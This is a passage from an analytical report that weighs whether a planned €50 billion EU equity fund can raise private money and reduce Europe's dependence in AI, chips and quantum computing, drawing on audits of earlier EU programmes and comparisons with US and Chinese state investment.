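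### What the EU's own funds have raised

The EU and the European Investment Bank Group already have several ways to invest in growing technology companies. These methods differ in where private investors put in money, so their headline amounts are hard to compare.

| Programme | Size or target | Public contribution | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Innovation Council Fund | Depends on the EU budget | All of the fund's original money | Up to €30 million per company |
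| European Tech Champions Initiative (2023) | €3.75 billion | All of it | Stakes in private funds that hold 15 unicorns |
| Its successor (November 2026) | More than €10 billion | About €2 billion | First decisions expected within weeks of the launch |
| TechEU | €70 billion by 2027 | The European Investment Bank Group's own financing | Loans, guarantees and equity |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | €5 billion | At least €1.2 billion | ICEYE |

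The European Innovation Council Fund invests EU money directly in companies, and private investors join one deal at a time. The Commission wanted to give the European Innovation Council another €2.7 billion, but the Parliament and the Council of ministers refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission plans to create fund to help scale-ups compete with China, US*. The Scaleup Europe Fund, legally part of the European Innovation Council Fund, raises private money before it chooses companies. That gives its manager more to invest but requires investors to trust the manager in advance.

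**The European Tech Champions Initiative** is the European Investment Bank Group's fund of funds with five governments. All of its money is public, and private investors contribute only to the funds it supports. Stanciuc reports that, according to the bank, those funds now hold 15 unicorns. This shows that the managers found valuable companies, but not how many of those companies would have raised the same money elsewhere. A unicorn may also owe its valuation mainly to investors who arrived before the fund did.

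The €10 billion announced with the initiative's successor combines commitments with weaker statements of intent. On 9 November 2026, seven member states committed about €2 billion to a new fund of funds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). Another 14 institutions, including banks and pension investors, declared an intention to channel more than €8 billion into European innovation and growing companies. That is about four times what the member states committed, but it need not pass through the new fund. Two of the institutions, Banco Santander and the pension manager APG, also belong to groups that helped found the Scaleup Europe Fund. If they count the same investment towards both, the EU will have raised less than the sum of the announcements.

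France and Belgium helped set up the first fund but are not among the seven countries in the second, though they may still join. Their absence is a small warning for the Commission, which needs national governments to contribute to a much larger fund.

TechEU is a financing programme of the European Investment Bank Group rather than a single fund. Stanciuc writes that it aims to "mobilise" €70 billion by 2027. When the bank launched the programme in 2025, it described the €70 billion as its own loans, guarantees and equity, which it hoped would support €250 billion of investment in total. On those figures, others would invest about €2.60 for each euro from the bank, and some of that would be public money. Much of the programme is lending, so reaching its target would be weak evidence of the planned equity fund's ability to attract investors who buy shares.

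### The Scaleup Europe Fund so far

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the closest precedent for the new fund. The Commission has committed €1 billion on equal terms with the other investors, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. Denmark's state investment fund, EIFO, has committed another €200 million, as Didymus (2026) reported in *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*. Public money therefore makes up at least 24% of the fund's €5 billion target. That is about 3.2 private euros for each public one, compared with four if only the Commission's money is counted. With the same mix, the new fund would need €12 billion of public money to reach €50 billion, rather than the €7.1 billion implied by a ratio of six to one.

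It is unclear how much the Scaleup Europe Fund has raised. The European Commission said in August that fundraising was still under way but gave no total. F4 Fund, a website that collects information on investors, says the Scaleup fund had raised roughly half its target by then. If that figure is right and includes the full public commitments, public and private investors had contributed similar amounts. More private money may well have followed, because many investors prefer to join a fund after seeing its first deals. Still, half the target would be only a tenth of the €25 billion the Commission eventually hopes for.

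The fund also took longer to start than planned. In October 2025 the Commission expected the first investments by spring 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund*. The potential founders listed at the time included the European Investment Bank Group and the Polish state bank BGK. Neither was on the list of founding investors in August 2026, though the German insurer Allianz had joined.

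Reports differ on when the fund made its first investment. Stanciuc dates the first of several investments to the autumn, but EQT (2026) announced the deal with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE on 5 August, a day after the fund was legally created. EQT added that the deal still needed regulatory approval, so it may not have closed until the autumn. The ICEYE deal appears to be the only one the fund has made public.

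A leverage figure can reveal little about a deal, as ICEYE's financing round shows. The round was worth €1 billion, of which €450 million was new money for ICEYE. EQT did not explain the rest, but in such rounds it commonly goes to earlier shareholders who sell some of their shares. Tech.eu's *Scaleup Europe Fund makes first investment, co-leading Iceye's €1BN round* (2026) reports that the American investment firm General Atlantic co-led the round, which ICEYE had announced in June.

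EQT has not disclosed how much the fund invested in ICEYE. If it was €200 million, of which €40 million came from the Commission, dividing the other €960 million in the round by €40 million would give a leverage of 24. The leverage would be about 10 if we counted only the new money for the company and assumed that the fund's whole investment was part of it. We cannot tell from either figure whether ICEYE would have raised less without the Commission.

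There are good reasons to think ICEYE could have raised much the same amount without the fund. Its valuation had risen from €2.4 billion to more than €10 billion in half a year, according to Staunstrup (2026) in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*. Paperjam's *The European Scale-up Fund selects Iceye as its first investment* reports that the company, by its own account, had a turnover of more than €250 million. But the innovation council had chosen EQT as the fund's manager in May, so the investors who agreed to the June round may already have expected the fund to take part.

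Supporters could also defend the deal as a way to influence who owns ICEYE. The company supplies satellite systems to seven European governments, which gives Europe a reason to want a European shareholder. This argument would hold even if the fund attracted no additional money, but it is weaker support for using ICEYE as proof that private investors follow public ones.

### What auditors found in earlier programmes

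In the two decades to mid-2018, the Commission committed €1.7 billion to 140 venture capital funds. The European Court of Auditors found limited evidence of what the money had achieved. In its evaluations, the Commission counted the funds and companies that had received support but did not estimate how the companies would have fared without it.

A 2011 study warned that the EU would struggle to place more than €300 million a year in venture funds, and that pressure to spend could lead to weaker investments and lower returns. The European market has grown, so the limit would be higher now. But a manager with €50 billion to invest and only a few hundred European companies large enough to receive it could face the same pressure.

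The auditors also objected to how the Commission defined private money. The Commission required at least 30% of each fund to come from private investors, down from 50% in the earliest programmes. However, it counted money that the European Investment Bank, the EIF and national public banks invested at their own risk as private. If a €100 million fund received €30 million from the EU budget, €40 million from these institutions at their own risk and €30 million from pension funds, the Commission would count 70% of it as private, while most people would count only the 30% from pension funds.

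Private investors had shown little interest, partly because returns were low. One EU programme from 2001 had realised a net loss of €82 million on €207 million, and its successor had lost €88 million on €470 million. Both still held investments that could recover some of the losses, and a single success can greatly improve a fund's results. For example, the EIF had put €15 million into one fund that had already returned €76 million, mostly because of one company.

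The auditors asked the Commission to consider giving up some of the EU's profits to private investors to make the funds more attractive. The Commission had insisted on equal terms, partly because unequal terms might count as state aid. The auditors replied that EU rules already set out when unequal profit-sharing is lawful. The Commission has kept equal terms in the Scaleup Europe Fund, so that fund will show how many private investors join without this incentive.

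The largest test of whether EU backing draws in private investors was the European Fund for Strategic Investments, which began in 2015 and gave the European Investment Bank Group an EU guarantee for riskier projects. The fund initially aimed to generate €315 billion of investment from €21 billion of public backing. In July 2018 the Commission said the fund had reached €335 billion, but auditors calculated that the contracts signed by then could produce at most €236 billion, according to Drycargomag's *EU investment plan's results may be overstated, auditors say*.

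The audit *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019) concluded that the plan had attracted additional investment and paid for many projects that could not otherwise have gone ahead, but had also partly replaced other EU finance. Some of the money went to projects that could have found other funding on different terms, according to the auditors' press release, *EFSI's effectiveness must be better substantiated* (2019).

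The EU later increased the public backing to €33.5 billion and the target to €500 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) explains how the backing was supposed to reach the target. The backing would let the bank group provide three times as much financing, about €100 billion. Each euro of that financing would go into projects worth five euros in total, which gives an overall multiplier of 15.

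By the end of 2022, the bank group reported €503 billion of investment. The auditors estimated that this was too high by €131 billion, or 26% of the reported total. Some of the total depended on money that had not reached companies or projects, and some belonged to other EU programmes. Without the excess, each euro of public backing had produced about €11 of investment instead of €15. If a €50 billion total were overstated by the same proportion, the correct figure would be €37 billion.

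The plan's official guidelines tied the target to signed contracts rather than payments, so the Commission and the bank had some basis for counting money before anyone had received it. But a year later, the reported total had dropped to €495 billion because clients had cancelled projects or borrowed less than they had agreed.

Even the corrected ratio does not apply to the new fund. The figure of 15 included public money from other sources, and much of the plan consisted of loans. A guarantee that absorbs a bank's first losses can support several times its own value in lending, since most borrowers repay. When a fund buys shares, each euro it spends provides only one euro of investment, and the rest has to come from other investors who decide to join.

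The auditors' correction removed only money that had not arrived or that the EU had counted in the wrong place. It left in whatever private investors would have spent anyway, because nobody knew how much that was. The Commission had not checked afterwards whether public money had caused the additional investment, and said it lacked the data to do so. Participating banks and funds gave the auditors mostly favourable answers, but they had benefited from the guarantee. The auditors told the Commission to develop a method for checking, and to apply the lesson to current and future guarantee programmes. That advice would cover the planned fund only if the EU budget backed it with a guarantee. If the EU bought shares in the fund directly, the Parliament and the Council would have to write a similar requirement into the law.

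## Whether earlier EU technology programmes met their targets

The Commission announced large sums for technology in its 2018 AI plan and with the 2022 Chips Act, but most of the money was to come from outside the EU's own funds, and the EU controlled only about 5% of it in each case. The Chips Act attracted much of the investment the Commission wanted but will probably miss its market-share target by a wide margin. Raising €50 billion would therefore not guarantee that Europe becomes less dependent.

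| Programme | Target | Who controlled the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan (2018) | €20 billion over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year | Mostly companies and governments | €7.9–9 billion in 2019; later years are hard to judge |
| Chips Act (2022) | 20% of the world market by 2030 | Mostly companies and governments | 11.7% forecast for 2030 |
| EuroHPC (2018) | World-class supercomputers, including one of the most powerful class by about 2023 | The EU and participating countries | Several machines delivered, the most powerful about two years late |
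| Batteries (2017) | A large European battery industry | Mostly companies | Capacity up about two hundredfold, mostly under Asian ownership |
| Hydrogen (2020) | 6 gigawatts of production equipment by 2024 | Mostly companies | Less than 1 gigawatt |

### The 2018 AI plan

The EU's first AI investment target was €20 billion of public and private money over three years, then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The EU budget would supply €1.5 billion over the first three years and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027, according to the European Court of Auditors (2024).

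The EU invested an estimated €7.9 billion to €9 billion in AI in 2019, according to AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service. This was ahead of the average of €6.7 billion a year required by the target then in force. Gupta (2026), in *€50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund and the EU tech funding record*, cites the same estimate but counts it as 40% to 45% of the annual target, because he compares it with the target of €20 billion a year, which only began in 2021.

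The European Court of Auditors found that the EU had had "little success" in developing its AI industry and had failed to keep up with global leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence*. The investment gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, Gupta notes. The Commission increased its own spending on AI research, but private co-funding did not rise significantly, Eunews reports. The auditors also called the investment targets outdated and vague and criticised the monitoring, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. Without good monitoring, it is hard to tell whether the EU has reached €20 billion in any year since.

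The EU itself spent €600 million less on AI than planned because of the late start of its research programme Horizon Europe in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). That was more than half of its planned contribution for one year.

The Commission has since announced much larger sums. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) reports that von der Leyen promised in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, €150 billion of it pledged by a business group, the European AI Champions Initiative. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven very large AI computing centres. PostQuantum's *Europe's Biggest AI Sovereignty Bet Had a Quantum Strategy Buried Inside It* (2026) reports that the Commission hopes up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion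 from private investors. It is too early to judge either plan.

### The Chips Act and Magdeburg

The Chips Act was the Commission's second attempt to raise Europe's share of chip production. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found that after the first attempt, in 2013, European manufacturing capacity grew substantially, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell. The Commission drew up the Chips Act in a hurry, without fully evaluating why the earlier strategy had failed, and the auditors warned that the same problems could recur.

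The Commission expected at least €86 billion of investment, half from public and other "policy-driven" sources and half from further private investment. It was responsible for only about €4.5 billion and had no power to coordinate what national governments spent. The auditors concluded that the EU was "very unlikely" to reach 20% by 2030, citing the Commission's forecast of 11.7%.

Even the full €86 billion would probably have been too little. ASML, which sells equipment to chip factories and so gains from more investment in them, estimated in 2022 that a 20% share would require about €251 billion and that just keeping an 8% share would take €63 billion.

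Intel's planned factory in Magdeburg, Germany, shows how much can depend on one company. Intel announced it in March 2022 and planned to make some of the world's most advanced chips there. Germany offered about €10 billion in subsidies. But Intel ran into financial trouble, paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

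The auditors thought 13 actual or potential factories could qualify for subsidies under the Act's new rules. Only two of them would have made the most advanced chips, and the chipmaker behind both had already put them on hold. The Commission has not approved a subsidy for Magdeburg, so Germany could keep its money, but Europe lost its best chance of making such chips by 2030.

Other factories are going ahead. The Taiwanese company TSMC is building one in Dresden with the European companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP, at a cost of more than €10 billion. The factory should start production in late 2027. Its chips will be less advanced than Intel's would have been, but they are the kind that European carmakers and other manufacturers mostly need.

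### Supercomputers, batteries and hydrogen

EuroHPC, the joint body that buys public supercomputers, has put several of the world's fastest machines into service. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, reached a billion billion calculations per second in 2025, about two years later than the Commission had first hoped. The German authorities paid about half the cost. EuroHPC delivered the machine it promised, but JUPITER relies on chips from the American company Nvidia, so Europe still depends on a foreign supplier.

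A purchase can also help a young industry by giving it a customer, whose experience with one machine can help improve the next. The physicist Tommaso Calarco, a leading figure in European quantum research, praises EuroHPC's quantum computing project for connecting research with production and "actual use", according to DirectIndustry (2026).

Gupta reports that Europe's battery capacity has grown about two hundredfold, though from almost nothing, and that Asian manufacturers account for most of it. The South Korean company LG runs a very large plant in Poland, and China's CATL makes batteries in Germany. EU limits on carbon dioxide from new cars gave these companies a growing market. Northvolt, the best-known European challenger, had access to the same market but went bankrupt.

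The EU's hydrogen programme has gone much worse. In 2020 the Commission set a target for Europe to have 6 gigawatts of electrolysers, machines that use electricity to extract hydrogen from water, by 2024. Europe had well under 1 gigawatt by then. For 2030 the Commission wants the EU to produce 10 million tonnes of renewable hydrogen a year and import another 10 million. In July 2024 the EU's auditors concluded that the EU was unlikely to meet the 2030 targets, which they said were based more on political will than on robust analysis.

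### Testing Gupta's explanation

The satellite navigation system Galileo fits Gupta's distinction between buying or guaranteeing a market and relying on other people's money. Companies were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but their partnership with the EU collapsed in 2007. The EU then paid instead, and Galileo began offering services in 2016, eight years later than first planned.

Gupta's explanation works less well for chips. The European Commission calculates that by late 2025, governments and companies had committed nearly 80% of the €43 billion in policy-driven investment, with only about 40% of the time gone. Although investment was ahead of schedule, Europe's market share barely moved. Gupta acknowledges this, but it means that a lack of money from governments and companies cannot be the main reason for the missed target. Relying on companies did affect what they built, because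 most chose less advanced chips that earn lower margins.

Hydrogen is also a difficult case for Gupta's argument, because the EU did try to create a market for it. The EU pays some producers a fixed amount per kilogram and requires member states to ensure that industry uses a minimum share of renewable hydrogen by 2030. Gupta could reply that a real guarantee would have covered the full price gap between renewable hydrogen and cheaper hydrogen made from natural gas. That is a fair answer, but it means that whether a programme counts as a guarantee depends partly on whether it worked.

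The AI plan fell short on some of its spending because the EU's own budget was delayed. The EU's 2015 investment plan relied heavily on money from other investors, but it reached about three-quarters of its €500 billion target, even on the auditors' lower estimate.

Five cases are too few to show whether EU technology programmes usually meet their targets, and some of the targets were harder than others. To meet the chip target, Europe's chip industry had to grow faster than those of Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States, all of which were subsidising their own factories. A fairer test would list every large EU technology programme before looking at the results and compare programmes with similar goals.

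The difficulty of the target explains the results at least as well as the source of the money does. If so, the fund could reach its €50 billion target, which is only a sum of money, and still fail to reduce Europe's dependence. Gupta's explanation is more useful for predicting whether the private money will arrive.

### Market share as a measure

The chip target was poorly defined from the start. The goal was 20% of the world's production of "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, and the Commission gave Europe's starting point as 10%. But that 10% was EU-headquartered companies' share of the whole chip industry's revenue. The European Court of Auditors noted that in 2020 no factory in the EU made anything close to the most advanced chips.

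Whether a programme appears to have succeeded can depend on how its results are measured. The European Commission's latest figure for Europe's chip share, under 10%, counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Intel is American, so its Magdeburg factory would have added nothing directly to that figure. Batteries look like a success because Gupta counts all factories in Europe, regardless of who owns them. If he counted them by ownership, as the Commission does with chips, most of the growth would disappear.

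Market share also doesn't measure absolute growth. Europe's chip manufacturing capacity should rise by more than 38% by 2030, but its share of the world total would stay at about 8% because other regions are expanding just as fast. The extra capacity would still help a carmaker that needs chips during a shortage.

Orgalim's *Chips Act 2*, a position paper from Europe's technology manufacturers, also criticises policymakers for putting too much emphasis on the most advanced chips, which make up only a fraction of European demand. During the pandemic, European industry ran short mostly of older types of chips. Some companies and experts told the Commission that keeping a minimum level of capacity and skills matters more than reaching the 20% target.

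These are good reasons to choose a better target next time, but they don't excuse the result. The Commission itself chose the 20% target, and one purpose of the Act was to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. Europe still gets almost all of its advanced chips from Asia and the United States.

### The Commission's answer

In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2025) said the Chips Act had "catalysed" more than €80 billion of investment and had helped maintain or perhaps increase Europe's market share. It blamed the pandemic for the lack of a formal impact assessment and pointed out that new factories depend on national subsidies, which can vary. It agreed to reassess whether the 20% target was feasible, but later than the auditors wanted.

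In its June 2026 evaluation, the European Commission described the €80 billion as "announced or planned" and included around €25 billion for projects that were still in preparation or awaiting decisions. Factories with approved subsidies accounted for about €32 billion. The Commission also reported that annual investment was five times higher than before the Act, but it compared an earlier figure for private money alone with a later one that includes subsidies.

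The Commission changed its approach in the second Chips Act, which it proposed in June. It wants to increase demand for European chips as well as supply, because it found that new factories may stand partly idle without reliable customers. It also plans a factory for the most advanced chips, with trial production between 2030 and 2033, too late to help much with the 2030 target. In its published answers, the Commission lists four aims for the new law, and none includes a market share.

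### From subsidies to shares

Subsidies and equity stakes can fail in different ways. Germany offered Intel a subsidy for a particular factory, and Intel could choose to build elsewhere or not at all. When a company cancels a factory before receiving its subsidy, the government keeps the money. The new fund would buy shares in European companies, which have fewer reasons to leave but may be less able to survive a bad year. It would lose its investment if a company spent the money and then failed. However, successful investments can pay for later ones, which a subsidy normally cannot do.

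The subsidy programmes are more informative about leverage. None of the following expected as much private money per public euro as the six reported for the new fund:

| Programme | Public money | Expected private money | Private euros per public euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint chip project (2018) | €1.9 billion | €6.5 billion | 3.4 |
| Second joint chip project (2023) | €8.1 billion | €13.7 billion | 1.7 |
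| First four factories under the Chips Act | €10.2 billion | €21 billion | 2.1 |
| AI computing centres (2026) | €10 billion | €20 billion | 2.0 |

The ratio of private to public money may also fall as public spending grows. The European Court of Auditors examined 14 large recipients of public money for chips. Between the 2014–2020 budget period and the current one, their public funding quadrupled while their own planned contribution slightly more than doubled, so their contribution per public euro fell from about €2.70 to about €1.50.

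These ratios don't apply directly to an equity fund. Governments subsidise chip factories because companies would otherwise build them where costs are lower or subsidies higher, so the public share has to be large. A profitable investment needs no subsidy, and private investors might invest six euros for every public euro if they expect good returns.

The Chips Act also included a small equity programme, which is a closer comparison for the planned fund. Through the European Innovation Council, the EU set aside €300 million for chip and quantum start-ups, hoping to attract €900 million of private money. It selected 24 companies and committed the whole amount within two years, mostly as equity. The European Commission considers this "highly effective" and takes the speed as a sign that the budget was too small. But the speed shows only that companies wanted the money, and the evaluation gives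 no figure for how much private investment followed.

A second part of the programme works through private venture funds. The EU and the European Investment Fund made €250 million available and hoped to mobilise €1.2 billion of equity. By late 2025, 31 companies had received €116 million. Venture funds invest over several years, so this part may still reach its target, but that target is less than 3% of the €50 billion the Commission now wants to raise.

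## Whether €50 billion is enough to reduce dependence in AI and quantum computing

Europe's quantum companies would struggle to spend €50 billion, and even a fifth of it would more than double what they now raise. In AI, the full €50 billion would cover about a month of what four American companies planned to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026. The fund's size is only part of the answer, because a European shareholder does not change where a company gets its chips or electricity.

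Spread over a seven-year budget, €50 billion comes to about €7.1 billion a year. Quantum technology would share it with AI, chips, cybersecurity and biotechnology. If each of the five received the same amount, which nobody has proposed, each would get about €1.4 billion a year. (The conversions below assume that a euro is worth about $1.15.)

### What quantum companies could absorb

An equal share of the fund would give the EU's quantum start-ups about €1.4 billion a year, more than the €1.1 billion they raised in total in 2025. If nothing else changed, it would narrow their funding gap with American start-ups from €5.9 billion to €4.5 billion a year.

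The fund would have difficulty finding enough companies to buy into. If it took 20% of each company it backed, investing €1.4 billion a year would require companies worth €7 billion in total. The Finnish quantum computer maker IQM, one of the most valuable in the EU, was valued at $1.8 billion in its planned merger. The fund would therefore need four or five companies of that size in the first year and as many again in the next, unless it kept investing in the same ones. Some repeat investment makes sense, but a fund under pressure to spend would bid up share prices and pay more for the same amount of engineering.

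In September 2025, the Californian company PsiQuantum raised $1 billion to begin building large quantum computers. The whole EU quantum sector raised only slightly more that year. A European company with a credible plan on that scale could use a very large investment, though many European companies may need a first customer before they need that much money.

### What AI companies raise and spend

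The leading American AI companies raise more in one financing than the fund hopes to raise in total. When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in all. A private sale alongside the listing brought the total to $119.5 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The company had already raised $65 billion in May, so it took in about €160 billion in six months, more than three times the fund's target.

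| Company | Recent financing | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $119.5 billion (November 2026) | About $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | About $122 billion (spring 2026) | About $850 billion |
| Mistral | €3 billion (2026) | More than €21 billion |

OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing, probably in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Mistral's funding round was the largest that any European technology company has completed, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The South Korean company Samsung led the round. Its co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has also announced an investment in ICEYE. The planned €50 billion could buy Mistral twice over, but less than 4% of Anthropic.

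AI companies spend much of this money on computing power, which they often rent from larger companies. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft published plans for a combined total of roughly $650 billion in capital spending that year, mostly on data centres. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the fund's annual average of €7.1 billion in about five days.

In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, or about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the new fund's largest possible investment under a 6% limit, €3 billion, would pay for about 57,000 chips. By comparison, Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, though Google's and Nvidia's chips differ in computing power. Mistral could stretch €3 billion further by renting chips or by borrowing against them, as it did in March, but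 its American competitors can do the same with far larger sums.

Europe may not need to match them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a strong model it released in December 2024 cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research, staff and the purchase of chips. A company that follows the leaders can reuse published methods and avoid repeating the leaders' failed experiments. A European company that stayed somewhat behind could still supply most of what a bank or ministry needs, and €3 billion would matter a great deal to it.

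In September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most value from it (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). In November, she asked for money to develop Europe's own frontier models, meaning models as capable as the best in the world. The fund could make a real difference to how much value Europe gains from frontier technology, but it is far too small to develop frontier models.

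### The €500 billion estimate

After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, twelve days before the Commission announced the fund, von der Leyen said Europe would have to invest at least €500 billion "according to our own estimates" (*Von der Leyen*, 2026, in the Danish newspaper B.T.). She was talking about AI, mainly computing power, so the estimate does not cover quantum computing.

Reports differ on what the €500 billion covers. *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, from the Austrian magazine trend.at (2026), mentions computing power and European frontier models, with money from private investors and the next EU budget. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026), von der Leyen had by 30 November included energy and mining minerals for chips, and said most of the money would be private. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at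 Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) notes that the EU has not adopted the sum as a funding goal.

None of these reports gives a calculation, a breakdown or an end date for the €500 billion, but the figure can be checked against a target from the same month. On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, published a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026). Its share today is about 5%, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article about a group of economists, policymakers and computer scientists who had proposed the same target in September.

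If the world's data-centre capacity grows fourfold by 2030, Europe's must grow twelvefold for Europe to triple its share. Virkkunen said in October that the EU had to triple its data-centre capacity within seven years (Sherlock, 2026, *EU tech chief says bloc needs to triple data centre capacity*). That increase would leave Europe with a smaller share than today if the rest of the world quadrupled its capacity.

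The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2025 that the world would invest about $5.2 trillion in AI data centres by 2030. To raise its share of total capacity from 5% to 15%, Europe would have to attract at least 15% of that investment, or $780 billion (about €680 billion). This rough check, which is not the Commission's method, suggests that €500 billion is a realistic order of magnitude for the target but may be too low.

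Part of that investment would happen without the EU. American companies build many data centres in Europe, and if the 15% target includes every data centre there, Microsoft and Amazon could help the EU reach it. Europe would then have more computing power close to its users and subject to its own planning and energy rules, but foreign companies would still control much of it.

The fund and the €500 billion also pay for different things. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that Europe creates more AI start-ups than the United States, and that the EU had already set up a successful fund for the many that lack finance. She said Europe now lacked large investment in chips and computing power. The Commission has separate plans for those, including very large AI computing centres. By von der Leyen's account, a second equity fund therefore addresses the problem on which the EU has made more progress, unless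 it also invests in companies that build chips and data centres.

### State shareholders in the United States and China

The US government has become a shareholder in technology companies too. In August 2025 it took just under 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, paying $20.47 a share. It used money already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, so the company gained little it did not expect. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business.

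The US government's stake in Intel made it harder for the company to sell its factories, but did not bring them any orders. A month before the deal, Intel had warned that it might stop developing its next generation of chipmaking technology unless it found a major customer. The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, also secured demand. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of MP's shares and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and buyers for all the magnets from its next factory.

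In quantum technology, the US Commerce Department announced letters of intent in May 2026 to give nine companies about $2 billion (€1.7 billion) in exchange for minority stakes, with half going to IBM. This is slightly more than quantum would receive from the European fund in one year if the fund were split equally among its technologies. Europe could therefore plausibly match American public money in this field, but the gap in private investment is larger.

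China has used state equity for longer. Its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about €44 billion at the time) from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors for its third round in 2024. That was roughly as much as its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, had raised combined. The European fund would be only slightly larger than that third round, and the Chinese fund invests in just one industry.

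China's government guidance funds resemble the European plan more closely, because public bodies contribute part of the money and try to attract the rest. Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University found that by early 2020 Chinese officials had set up more than 1,700 of these funds, which had raised 4.8 trillion yuan towards a combined target of 11 trillion. A similar shortfall would leave the EU with about €22 billion. Much of the Chinese money came from state banks and state-owned companies, and the EU cannot order such institutions to invest. At the end of 2025 China added a national venture fund that focuses on small, young companies and has a life of 20 years, twice as long as a typical private fund.

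Over a decade, China has invested more than €80 billion of state equity in chips. This has helped it build a large industry, and its leading manufacturer, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips. But China still has no replacement for ASML, the only producer of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips efficiently, and the Dutch government does not allow those machines to be exported to China. The European fund would be smaller and spread across more technologies, so it is unlikely to replace several foreign suppliers.

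ASML also gives Europe some power over other countries. The September strategy that Stanciuc reports on calls on willing member states to use such bottlenecks. Its supporters include the Nobel economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager. A country that needs Dutch machines has a reason not to cut off Europe's supply of chips. This deterrence costs far less than building a European Nvidia, but carrying out the threat would hurt ASML. Washington also has power over ASML, because the company's most advanced machines contain a light source developed and built in California.

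### What a stake changes

Buying enough of a company to block its sale can be very expensive. At Mistral's latest valuation, the Scaleup Europe Fund's maximum investment of €300 million would buy about 1.4% of the company, and €3 billion would buy 14%. In a French public limited company, a shareholder with more than a third can block major decisions such as a merger. A third of Mistral would cost €7 billion, or 14% of the new fund's €50 billion target. Investing early or negotiating a veto would be cheaper.

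Even if Mistral were fully European-owned, it would still depend on Nvidia, which is its supplier and one of its shareholders. Mistral describes sovereignty as control over data, models, computing and the systems that customers use. A customer can control all four in a Paris data centre and still need new American chips every few years. Anthropic also relies on other companies' chips, but its suppliers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are all American, so no foreign government can order them to stop supplying it.

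US export controls could limit Europe's access to AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 member states. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Had the rule taken effect, a public stake in the French AI developer Mistral would not have helped a Polish data centre get Nvidia chips. The fund could invest in European chip designers instead, but that would mostly shift the dependence to foreign manufacturers. The French company SiPearl, for example, designed a processor for European supercomputers, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

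Ownership does more to protect access to AI models. NewsIreland.EU reports that the United States was restricting foreign access to advanced models when von der Leyen warned on 30 November that, with foreign AI, Europe's progress would be "at the mercy of others". A developer that stays European could keep supplying updates during such a dispute. Some of this protection doesn't depend on who owns the developer. Mistral publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of its models, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running those models even if Mistral is sold. Open models from American or Chinese companies offer the same continuity, but users would still depend on those companies for the models that succeed them.

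Some obstacles are outside an investor's control, such as how long data centres wait for a grid connection. Data centres use 2.5% of the EU's electricity, according to the European Commission, which warns that rising demand could overload grids and push up prices. In Ireland they already use more than a fifth of the electricity, and for several years new data centres around Dublin could hardly get a grid connection. The Commission's plan for data centres aims to give businesses and governments the capacity they need by 2035, five years after the date in Snabe's plan.

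European companies also need customers. In Dublin, EU leaders discussed a note that listed computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software as products that come from foreign suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026). In several of these markets, European alternatives exist but have few large customers. Macron wrote after the meeting that companies Europe wants to keep should also get their "first big orders" in Europe, trend.at reports.

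| Dependence | What an equity stake can do | What else Europe would need |
|---|---|---|
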